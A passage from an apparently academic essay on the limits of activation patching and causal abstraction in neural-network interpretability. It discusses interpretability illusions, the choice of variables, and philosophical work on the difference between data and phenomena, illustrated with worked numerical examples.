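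These errors threaten neutrality less than the choice of baseline does, because anyone who doubts an estimate can run the exact patch. But exact patching isn't always better for finding circuits. On IOI in the model Qwen-2.5, Mueller and colleagues gave it a distance of 0.49 on their benchmark, where lower is better, compared with 0.15 for the basic gradient estimate and 0.02 or less for two versions that average the slope. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching may also do worse because it measures each edge alone, whereas testing a circuit removes many edges at once. In the AND gate, for example, the effect of changing A depends on the state of B. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that, in general, patching a single site cannot justify using the measured effect to describe the rest of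 a circuit.

### Components that compensate for an ablation

Removing a component can change what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

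Later components can compensate for part of an ablated head's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 percent for this compensation. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference. If later components add an extra 1.4 after the ablation, the measured drop is only 0.6. This drop correctly measures what the model loses without the head, but a researcher who uses it as a measure of the head's normal contribution will underestimate that contribution by 70 percent.

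*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces some compensation to the final normalisation step rather than to a backup component. Suppose that this step divides a vector by its length, and that the first coordinate favours the right answer. A head adds (1, 4) to a stream of (2, 0), which makes (3, 4). The length is 5, so the first coordinate becomes 0.6 after normalisation. Without the head, it becomes 1. Removing the head therefore increases support for the right answer, although the head's own output favours that answer. The paper reports a case like this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation could have compensated.

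### States that the network never reaches by itself

A patch can also put the network in a state that no prompt would produce. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they added noise to the IOI prompts. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58 percent of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave the two names 26 and 21 percent. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers did not bring back the usual pattern, although it did when the corrupted prompt contained ordinary words.

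Many researchers prefer to patch in activations from real prompts because each inserted value is then one that the component could take. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that realistic values can still combine into an unrealistic state. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The paper proves that some patch of this kind will leave the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes. It also reports unnatural states in practice with three common kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

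Some of these states are harmless. If later layers do not use the direction in which the patched activation is unusual, that difference does not affect the output. In other cases, the patch produces the expected answer through computations the network does not normally use. For example, Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts activations into classes A and B. One of its three hidden units computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and passes on the result only if it is positive.

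- The natural A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is off for all four.
- The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5).
- The unit now outputs 0.5, and the other two hidden units output 0. The network therefore answers "A" entirely because of a unit that no natural activation switches on.

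Someone who checked only the answer would think the patch had revealed how the network recognises A. According to Grant and colleagues, a hidden change like this can have no visible effect in one context and produce a wrong answer in another.

Researchers have trained interventions to stay close to natural activations. In an artificial task, this cut the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. This training lowers, but does not remove, the risk that an intervention works through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

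Whether a state is harmful depends on the claim being tested, so there is no general list of harmless states. An unusual activation that later layers cancel out does not undermine a claim about the output, but it may undermine a claim about an intermediate step. Grant and colleagues say that nobody could write a complete list without treating some scientific claims as superior to others. A patching result can therefore be neutral evidence in a dispute about what the network outputs but unreliable in a dispute about how it normally produces that output.

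### Results that hold across protocols

Rival theorists can all accept a fully described patching result, just as they can accept an attribution score with a stated baseline. A full description gives the prompts, the activation that was replaced, its replacement, the metric, and how much the metric changed. A result from another protocol can't contradict it, because that protocol measures something else.

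Positive results also support a broader conclusion than null results do. If any patch at a head changes the output, the head *can* influence the output, even if ten other protocols found no effect. A null result from one protocol is weak evidence that the head does nothing, since the head might be one input of an OR gate, or later layers might have compensated for its loss. Even after a positive result, showing that the head normally has this effect requires evidence that the patched state resembles natural ones.

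Rankings of components stay moderately consistent across methods, as Li and Janson's correlations show, and so does membership of a well-studied circuit. Zhang and Nanda detected different heads with two kinds of corruption, but every head they detected was already in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, so the two methods differed only in which circuit members they missed.

The size of an effect, a faithfulness percentage and the exact boundary of a circuit all depend on the experimental protocol. Researchers can make a result more general by testing it under more protocols. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further by checking a circuit against every replacement value that a continuous range of inputs could produce. If the circuit passes, the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary replacement value, such as zero or the average, but it still depends on the range of inputs and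 on how much error the researcher allows.

Researchers who disagree about how a model works can therefore still use patching to settle whether a head has any influence on an answer. They have to agree on what a task includes before they can settle whether the head belongs to *the* circuit for it. Miller and colleagues' compiled program shows that even complete knowledge of the network would not determine what the task includes.

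## Whether interventions identify the right variables

Patching can show whether an attention head influences an answer, and the model's code defines what counts as a head. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that the network represents which city a landmark is in and that this representation causes the answer. The code doesn't define a "city" variable, so a researcher has to propose one, perhaps as a direction in activation space, before intervening on it.

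### Why manipulation seems to need little theory

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that manipulating something can justify believing in it even while theories of it remain unsettled. His example was a search for quarks in which physicists measured the charge on a small niobium ball and changed it by spraying the ball with electrons or positrons. Hacking thought that people who can use electrons to study something else have good reason to believe in electrons. The physicists relied on modest, well-tested facts about what electrons do, and they could agree on these facts while disagreeing about what an electron ultimately is.

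Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network's features to subatomic particles, because researchers posit both to explain what they observe. If the comparison holds, a researcher who amplifies a "Paris" feature and gets the predicted answer has evidence for the feature that does not depend on a theory of representation.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives an influential account of what such a manipulation shows. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. To test for a direct effect, the experimenter also holds the other variables fixed. Mueller and colleagues give the version that interpretability researchers commonly use:

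IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

IE is the indirect effect, m is the output metric and x is the prompt. The variable z has the value z₁ in a normal run, and "do" means that the researcher sets z to z₂. Neither the formula nor Woodward's definition determines which variable z should be.

### Two lists of causes for one system

Suppose a system has two variables, X and Y, and its output equals X. At X = 3 and Y = 1, the output is 3. Raising X to 4 raises the output to 4, and changing Y does not affect the output, so only X causes it.

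Another researcher describes the same system with S = X + Y and D = X − Y, so the output is (S + D)/2. Both variables are causes on this description, because raising S from 4 to 6 while holding D at 2 raises the output from 3 to 4, and raising D from 2 to 4 while holding S at 4 does the same.

The two researchers agree about every run. Moving S from 4 to 6 with D fixed puts the system at X = 4 and Y = 2, which the first researcher would call changing two variables at once. Whether a manipulation changes only one variable depends on which other variables are on the researcher's list.

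*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a logic circuit with four binary inputs. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Both B₁ and B₂ are causes of the output. One can also describe the same circuit with D₁, which equals B₁, and D₂, which is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The output then equals D₂, and D₁ has no effect on it, because changing D₁ alone means flipping both B₁ and B₂, which doesn't change whether they are equal.

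In *Green and Grue Causal Variables* (2016), Frederick Eberhardt asked how far interventions, or a preference for simpler models, could help choose between equivalent sets of variables in linear causal models. The title refers to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined by then. Interventions can help if researchers already know which manipulations change one variable at a time, but which manipulations do this depends on the set of variables they choose.

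Woodward's *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016) discusses ways to choose variables. Ideally, an experimenter can set each variable independently of the others, and the effect of changing it doesn't depend on how it is changed. Total cholesterol is a poor variable by the second standard, because raising it through LDL and raising it through HDL have different implications for heart disease.

The two lists in the first example differ in stability of effect but not in independence, since every pair of values for S and D corresponds to a pair for X and Y. Raising S by 2 raises the output by 1 if D stays fixed, by 2 if only X changes, and not at all if only Y changes. Raising X by 1 always raises the output by 1. This is a good reason to prefer X, and someone who started with S and D could accept it.

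The choice is rarely so easy in a network, where a variable should also correspond to something in the input. Complete access to the network makes the choice harder in one respect. In a laboratory, only some manipulations are practical, which gives experimenters a rough guide to the parts of a system. In a network, a hook can write any vector, so changing S with D fixed is as easy as changing X with Y fixed.

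### Patching through a direction the network does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the choice of variable can mislead a patching experiment. They studied patches that replace only part of an activation, namely its component along a chosen direction v. If A is the source run and B is the run that receives the patch, the new activation is:

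patched = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B)v

In a minimal case, a network's state is (u, d), where u is 1 if the input has some feature and −1 if it doesn't, and d is always 0. The output equals d, so it is always 0 and the feature doesn't affect it. A researcher patches from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along v = (1, 1)/√2.

1. The source has a component of 1/√2 along v, and the target has −1/√2.
2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the target.
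3. The patched state is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).
4. The output changes from 0 to 1.

Patching in the other direction gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. The output therefore follows the feature's value in the source run, as if the network used the feature. But patching u alone has no effect because the output doesn't depend on u, and patching d alone has no effect because d is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like u *causally disconnected* and one like d *dormant*. The diagonal patch takes the difference in u between the two runs and adds half of it to d.

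This is the same problem as with S and D. If X is d and Y is u, patching along the diagonal sets S while holding D fixed.

A patch of this kind can even have the same effect as patching the real mechanism. In a toy network that Makelov and colleagues built, an input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, which is x. When we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, replacing the third number gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5, so we cannot tell from the patched output which route normally carries the input.

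Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to avoid predicting that name. Inserting the signal from a prompt with the two names swapped should therefore make the wrong name more likely than the right one. To find where the model stores the signal, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction along which patching has the intended effect on the output.

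| Activation patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Patches that made the model choose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of feed-forward layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| The direction DAS found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A reduction above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average. Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name, whereas patching one direction inside the layer removed almost half of that preference. Most of the single direction's effect depended on a part of it that the layer's output matrix discards. The matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on later computation.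 For the direction patched in the residual stream, by contrast, removing the disconnected part left a reduction of 127.5 percent.

Makelov and colleagues expect such cases to be common. If one attention head sends a signal to a later head through the residual stream, every feed-forward layer in between also receives it. Each layer's neurons will respond differently to different signals, which gives a disconnected direction. The layer's output matrix can also write to the direction that the later head reads, which gives a dormant direction. The researchers found misleading directions even after replacing a layer's weights with random numbers.

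The result also bears on fact editing, in which researchers make a small change to one weight matrix so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question. Peter Hase and colleagues had found that edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated such edits in layers 20 to 35 with interventions along single directions. Without the disconnected part, these interventions had almost no effect. A successful edit at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores the fact.

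This weakens the analogy with Hacking's electrons, though his argument can be defended. Physicists use electrons for many purposes besides the one that first led them to believe in electrons. A direction trained with DAS to produce one change in one task hasn't met that standard.

### Whether the direction is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the misleading direction an "interpretability illusion". The developers of DAS rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that such directions reflect how networks represent things, and that Makelov's test for illusions also rejects directions that everyone would accept.

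Wu and colleagues use the example of the third hidden number in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of x. The output depends only on the hidden activation's dot product with (0, 2, 1), so only a direction's projection onto that vector affects the output. For the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), the projection is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched along this projection alone, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8, compared with 5 when they patched along the whole direction, so the true carrier looks like an illusion by the test.

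The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the projection at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, so the true carrier passes. The misleading direction also passes, because it has the same relevant part after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the true carrier's 1.8. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in this network, but it fails because the output depends on only one direction. The test can discriminate better in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

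The toy network also shows why it is hard to say which direction carries x. The network writes x along (1, 0, 1) and reads it along (0, 2, 1), and the axis of the third hidden number matches neither direction. Wu and colleagues make the more general point that nothing prevents the activations that inputs produce from having components along directions that later layers ignore.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could reliably change the answer. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object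 that such a direction may only have learned to return the source prompt's answer.

The deepest disagreement is about which variables correctly describe the network. If one rotates the toy network's axes so that the misleading direction becomes an axis, the network computes x − x + x. Two of the terms normally cancel, but after one of them is patched, they no longer do. Wu and colleagues regard this as a second correct description. Makelov and colleagues accept that it works for the toy network. They also accept that GPT-2's feed-forward layer might contain two signals that cancel, but they consider this unlikely because strong features should rarely cancel almost exactly. They also think that explanations should respect the boundaries between attention heads and feed-forward layers, which tend to do different jobs.

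The experiment with random weights is the best evidence for their view. If a direction can be found whatever the layer's weights are, finding it reveals little about what the layer has learned. But the experiment doesn't rule out cancelling signals in some trained layers. Patching whole layers can't settle that question, because it would have little or no effect whether the signals cancelled or were absent.

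### Matching a network to an algorithm

DAS belongs to a larger project, *causal abstraction*, which gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network implements an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues define it with two maps. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

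τ(Run(networkᵢ)) = Run(algorithm_ω(i))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

The circuit that compares pairs of inputs is an example. A small network can have one hidden unit that computes x₁ − x₂ and another that computes x₂ − x₁, both with negative results replaced by zero. The two units are equal only if the inputs match, so τ can set B₁ to 1 if the units are equal and to 0 otherwise. If the inputs are (0, 1, 1, 1), then B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and the circuit's output is 0. If a researcher then replaces the two units' values with those from an input that begins (0, 0), B₁ becomes 1 and the circuit's output changes to 1. The network has to match the circuit under this intervention and every other one that the maps cover.

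This is much more demanding than matching outputs on ordinary inputs. But the definition requires only that suitable maps exist, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these maps aren't unique for a given network and algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under corresponding interventions alone does not reveal where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network.

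### When the map can be arbitrarily complex

DAS normally looks for the algorithm's variables after rotating the activations, which assumes that the network represents them along directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that *any* algorithm for a task then abstracts *any* network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

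- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the activations preserve all the information in the input, so a sufficiently complex map can pair each activation with whatever state the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

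The experiments went further than the theorem by including models that could not perform the task. Sutter and colleagues trained maps between Pythia language models and a simple algorithm for the indirect object task, then measured how often the model's answer after an intervention matched the algorithm's prediction. With a complex map, the match was perfect even for models with random weights. For the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps approached a perfect score only once the model had finished training.

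The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it will work on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested the complex maps on names that had not appeared in training, the scores were low. Testing on new examples can therefore expose some maps that have only memorised answers. But the same maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so whether a test exposes memorisation depends on what it varies.

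Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the theorem, but it also assumes an answer to a question that interpretability researchers dispute, which is whether a network stores a variable along a direction. A high score from a linear map is useful evidence in that dispute, but a low score could mean either that the network lacks the variable or that it stores the variable in another form. Sutter and colleagues say that the match between linear scores and the model's own progress inclines them toward the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify the inference formally.

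Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" from the number of the subject. An engineer adds a neuron that records the subject's grammatical gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose the neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then (−2, −1), and "the woman" is (2, −1). Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1), which makes the verb plural. The experiment seems to show that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

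In Makelov's cases the direction that changed the output was normally inactive. Here the model uses that direction all the time, but for something else, so checking for dormant directions would not detect the mistake. Testing on new nouns would not detect it either, because the extra neuron encodes their gender too. The paper reports that DAS found such features in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks when it used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

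### How many explanations fit one small network

In networks with a handful of neurons, researchers can count the rival explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). Several combinations of simpler gates compute XOR. One combination checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

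They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. Eighty-five different parts of the network computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to assign logic gates to the neurons consistently with the neurons' activations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

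As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so a wrong explanation can easily pass the test. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which might rule out more candidates. But the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. The usual criteria therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation, but nobody has made a comparable count for a whole language model, so we don't know how many explanations a typical one allows.

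Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a single idealised explanation, consisting of its own internal computations. The counts are compatible with that view, because a unique explanation could exist even if the tests cannot identify it, but they are a reason not to treat a perfect score as proof of having found it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler circuits would solve the problem, since an explanation with one extra node may describe an entirely different algorithm.

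### Stating what an intervention can establish

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state three things when they make a causal claim. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer their question. The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations needed to measure it. The *equivalence class* is the group of hypotheses that the evidence leaves open.

For the disputed direction in GPT-2, the estimand could be how much the preference for the right name falls, on average, after a patch along that direction. The intervention class would be patches along single directions, using values from prompts with the names swapped. The equivalence class would include the hypotheses that the layer normally plays no part in the task and that it contains two signals that cancel. Makelov's and Wu's teams could both accept this description.

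The scheme also helps identify claims that go beyond the evidence. Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can conclude that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer produces it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can't conclude that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the change will work on new kinds of attack. An average effect also doesn't show what would have made the model refuse a particular request that it granted.

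More evidence doesn't always shrink the equivalence class. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, more data of the same kind won't show which of them a direction represents. A researcher would need texts in which one changes without the other. In the imagined grammar model, cutting the gender neuron's input would leave every answer unchanged, which would show that the model doesn't use the neuron to choose its verbs. Real models don't have such a clearly separate neuron, so researchers running the same test on them must decide what to cut.

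Stating the intervention class leaves open which interventions researchers *should* allow. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the argument over illusions depends on the purpose of an explanation. A direction that reliably changes a model's answers is a success for someone who wants to control the model, even if the model never uses that direction, but it may be a mistake for someone who wants to know how the model normally chooses a name. Even people who share the second aim can disagree about whether a variable may mix directions that the network ordinarily keeps separate, and patching along a mixed direction can't resolve that disagreement.

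## From recorded data to stable phenomena

Researchers who disagree about which variables a network uses can still agree on the size of a patching effect on one prompt. But they usually want to know what recurs across prompts, such as whether an attention head generally copies names, and they have to infer this from many differing measurements.

In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) argue that most sciences have to infer stable phenomena from recorded data, and that philosophers of observation had neglected this task. (James Woodward also wrote the account of intervention that many interpretability researchers use.) *Data* are the records that an experiment produces, such as photographs, instrument readings and test scores. *Phenomena* are the stable features of the world that scientists infer from those records, such as the decay of a particle or the effect of damage to the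 frontal lobes. Data depend on the details of one experiment, whereas a phenomenon should show up under several detection methods. On this view, theories explain phenomena but usually not data.

### The melting point of lead

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave "lead melts at 327 degrees C" as an example of a law about observable things. Bogen and Woodward reply that nobody observes this. In a standard method, the experimenter puts powdered metal in a thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and takes a reading when the tube changes colour. The sensor is never at quite the same temperature as the metal, and the experimenter never takes the reading at the exact moment melting begins, so repeated measurements give different readings. If the readings are 327.2, 327.9 and 327.4, their mean is 327.5, which the thermometer never showed.

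Woodward later put this into a formula:

dᵢ = f(M, uᵢ)

Here dᵢ is one reading, M is the true melting point, and uᵢ stands for everything else that affected that reading, such as impurities in the sample or a delay in noticing the colour change. In the simplest case the influences add up, so dᵢ = M + uᵢ. If M is 327.5, the other causes contributed −0.3, 0.4 and −0.1 to the three readings.

Experimenters know neither M nor the values of uᵢ. They assume that the other causes act independently, are roughly equal in size, raise readings as often as they lower them, and add together. If these assumptions hold, the readings will roughly follow a bell curve, their mean will be a good estimate of M, and their spread will indicate how far off the estimate is likely to be.

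A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but not why one particular reading was 327.9. Bogen and Woodward say a systematic explanation should show in detail how the outcome depends on the factors it cites, and should connect many different facts through a few common factors. An explanation of the 327.9 reading would have to mention how quickly the experimenter reacted, and the next reading would need a different explanation. Bogen and Woodward accept that the melting point was *one* of the causes of each reading, but citing it falls well short of a systematic explanation.

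### Testing the procedure

If Bogen and Woodward are right, perception matters less to science than Fodor and Churchland supposed in their debate. Expectations do sometimes distort what scientists see. In the early twentieth century, French physicists reported detecting N-rays, which do not exist, partly because national pride and the recent discovery of X-rays had prepared them to believe in a new kind of radiation. But settling whether observation in general is theory-laden would not have exposed the mistake. Bogen and Woodward describe themselves as "bearish on perception and bullish on data-analysis", and they think the useful question about any data is whether they are reliable evidence for the phenomenon being studied.

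A dispute from the 1920s illustrates this. Ernest Rutherford's group at Cambridge and a rival group in Vienna disagreed about whether elements such as carbon emit protons when alpha particles strike them. Both groups relied on people who watched a screen through a microscope and counted faint flashes. The Cambridge group tested observers and found that the Vienna group's kept reporting proton flashes even when a shield completely blocked the supposed source. This was strong evidence that the Vienna counts were unreliable. It required no theory of how vision works, and people had equal reason to accept it whether or not they expected carbon to emit protons.

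Hanson's two microbiologists disagreed about whether a stain had revealed a structure or created it. Bogen and Woodward suggest they could investigate by trying a different stain, examining an unstained specimen, or manipulating the structure to see whether it behaves as expected. None of these tests requires a full theory of the instrument. Microscopists made reliable observations before 1873, when Ernst Abbe worked out how a microscope forms its image.

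Physicists at CERN faced a harder version of the problem in 1973, when they were looking for weak neutral currents. The Weinberg-Salam theory predicted that a neutrino could strike a proton or neutron without producing a muon. A photograph of the event would show a short shower of tracks but no long muon track. Stray neutrons could produce the same picture. The physicists picked out roughly 100 candidates from about 290,000 photographs, and nobody could calculate from basic principles how many of the candidates were due to neutrons.

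The physicists ran several simulations based on different assumptions, which together put an upper limit on the number of neutron events. They also found that the candidates were spread fairly evenly through most of the chamber, whereas neutrons should mostly interact near its walls. They did not need to know what had caused any particular photograph, and could not have learned it from either argument.

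Bogen and Woodward use such cases to explain why phenomena tend to survive changes of theory. Scientists often replace their explanation of a phenomenon but seldom have to withdraw the phenomenon itself, because they judged the data reliable largely without using that explanation. A phenomenon established in this way would be dispute-neutral between the theories proposed to explain it, even though scientists need many assumptions to infer it from the data.

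### Choosing a pattern and trusting the data

In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (1997), James McAllister objected that data do not determine which pattern to look for. Any set of readings can be described as any pattern plus some amount of noise. The three lead readings fit a constant 327.5 with small errors, but they also fit a curve through all three with no error. McAllister concluded that investigators decide which patterns count as phenomena. According to Glymour's summary in *Data And Phenomena* (2000), McAllister's version of the distinction implies that phenomena are theory-laden, and so is any support they give to a theory.

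New data restrict this choice more than the example suggests. The curve implies a specific value for the fourth reading, and that value will almost certainly be wrong. Far fewer patterns persist in new samples and with other instruments than fit a single set of numbers. But several may still persist, and if they do, McAllister's point holds.

Glymour rejects McAllister's conclusion and also argues that science does not need a distinction between data and phenomena. Statisticians already distinguish a sample from the population it comes from, which is some reason to think the distinction redundant. But the two distinctions are not quite the same, because even the whole population of readings can misrepresent the phenomenon. If a thermometer always reads half a degree too high, the average of every reading it could ever give is 328, although the melting point is 327.5.

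*Bogen and Woodward’s data-phenomena distinction, forms of theory-ladenness* (Schindler, 2009) presents a more direct challenge, arguing that scientists sometimes use the theory they are testing to decide which data to trust. They may ignore data that seem irrelevant from their theoretical perspective, as Schindler argues happened with the striped pattern of magnetism on the sea floor. They may also depend on the tested theory to judge whether data are reliable, as he argues happened with the neutral currents at CERN. If Schindler is right about CERN, physicists partly relied on the Weinberg-Salam theory when they accepted the evidence for it, and a sceptic could reasonably have asked for better evidence.

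In his 2011 paper *Data and Phenomena: A Restatement and Defense*, Woodward accepts that researchers always need substantive empirical assumptions to infer a phenomenon from data, but he denies that these assumptions usually come from the theory that explains the phenomenon. Because this is a claim about what usually happens, one counterexample does not refute it, but researchers still have to check the particular assumptions in each new case. For example, the argument from the location of the CERN events depends on how far neutrons travel through matter, which opponents of the Weinberg-Salam theory had no special reason to dispute.

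### The effect of one attention head

Suppose researchers think an attention head helps a language model choose the right name in a sentence. On each of five prompts, they replace the head's activation with its average and measure how much the model's preference for the right name falls. The invented results are 0.42, 0.35, 0.51, 0.38 and 0.44.

The mean effect is 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.061 and a standard error of 0.03 (0.061/√5). In Woodward's formula, each dᵢ is the effect on one prompt, M is the head's typical contribution on prompts of this kind, and uᵢ is the variation due to names, wording and anything else that differs between prompts. With 500 prompts and the same spread, the standard error would be less than 0.003.

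This precision does not protect against a biased method. Ablation experiments have shown that a replacement value can disturb later layers as well as remove information. Suppose this disturbance adds 0.10 to each of the five results. The part due to lost information is then 0.32 on average, but the measured mean is 0.42, and it would still be 0.42 after 500 prompts. The spread of the results does not reveal the bias, because an error that is the same on every prompt does not add to the spread. Researchers can look for the bias only by changing the method, much as microscopists change the stain.

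If a different replacement value gives a mean of 0.30, it may be unclear which figure is right. Lead has the same melting point whichever thermometer one uses, but a head may not have a single effect size that all ablation methods measure. Bogen and Woodward say that if the characteristics of a supposed phenomenon vary greatly with the detection procedure, one should suspect an artefact. By that standard, "the head supports the right name" could be a phenomenon, since it holds under both methods, while "the head contributes 0.42" would only describe one procedure's result.

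The scatter also means something different in the two cases. A reading of 327.9 for the lead is an error, but an effect of 0.51 is not, because the component really does matter more on some prompts than on others, as with the edges that Méloux and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small. Averaging can therefore remove the pattern that researchers are looking for. If the head contributed 0.84 whenever the right name came first in the sentence and nothing when it came second, a balanced set of prompts would also give a mean of 0.42, although no prompt would show an effect near that size.

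McAllister's objection is stronger here than for lead. "The head contributes 0.42 on average" and "the head contributes 0.84 when the right name comes first" would both be true of the same readings. A researcher who thinks the head copies names may prefer the first description, and one who thinks it tracks word order the second. They can make progress by changing the proportion of prompts that put the right name first. If three-quarters do, the second description predicts a mean of 0.63, while the first gives no reason to expect a change.

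Nobody can carry out this check from a published mean alone. In *Evidence Enriched* (2018), the philosopher Nora Mills Boyd argues that evidence should include the records of how researchers collected and processed their data. Someone who rejects an assumption can then go back to the last stage that doesn't depend on it and proceed differently. For the attention head, this means keeping each prompt and its result, the activations, the version of the weights, the hook point, the replacement value and the code. A critic who distrusts averaging can then start from the five separate effects, and one who distrusts the ablation method can start from the stored activations. The result still depends on theory, but people with different theories can reuse most of the work.

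### Deriving a reading from the weights

Bogen and Woodward thought that no single theory could predict an individual thermometer reading, because it depends on too many changeable and unknown causes. In a neural network, by contrast, the weights and the prompt determine every activation, apart from rounding, so anyone can calculate the 0.35 effect found on the second prompt. Researchers can also inspect everything in uᵢ. To test whether a name made the difference, they can replace it and leave everything else unchanged, which nobody can do with an experimenter's reaction time.

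The hypothesis that the head copies names, however, implies that removing the head should weaken the model's preference for the right name, not that the reading should be 0.35. The arithmetic fully meets the first of Bogen and Woodward's standards for a systematic explanation, since it shows how the reading depends on its causes. It fails the second, because it does not connect the readings to one another. Deriving 0.51 for the third prompt takes another complete run through the network, which reveals nothing more about what the two prompts have in common. Bogen and Woodward's division of labour therefore still holds in a modified form, in which the arithmetic gives the data and a theory of the circuit explains the pattern in them.

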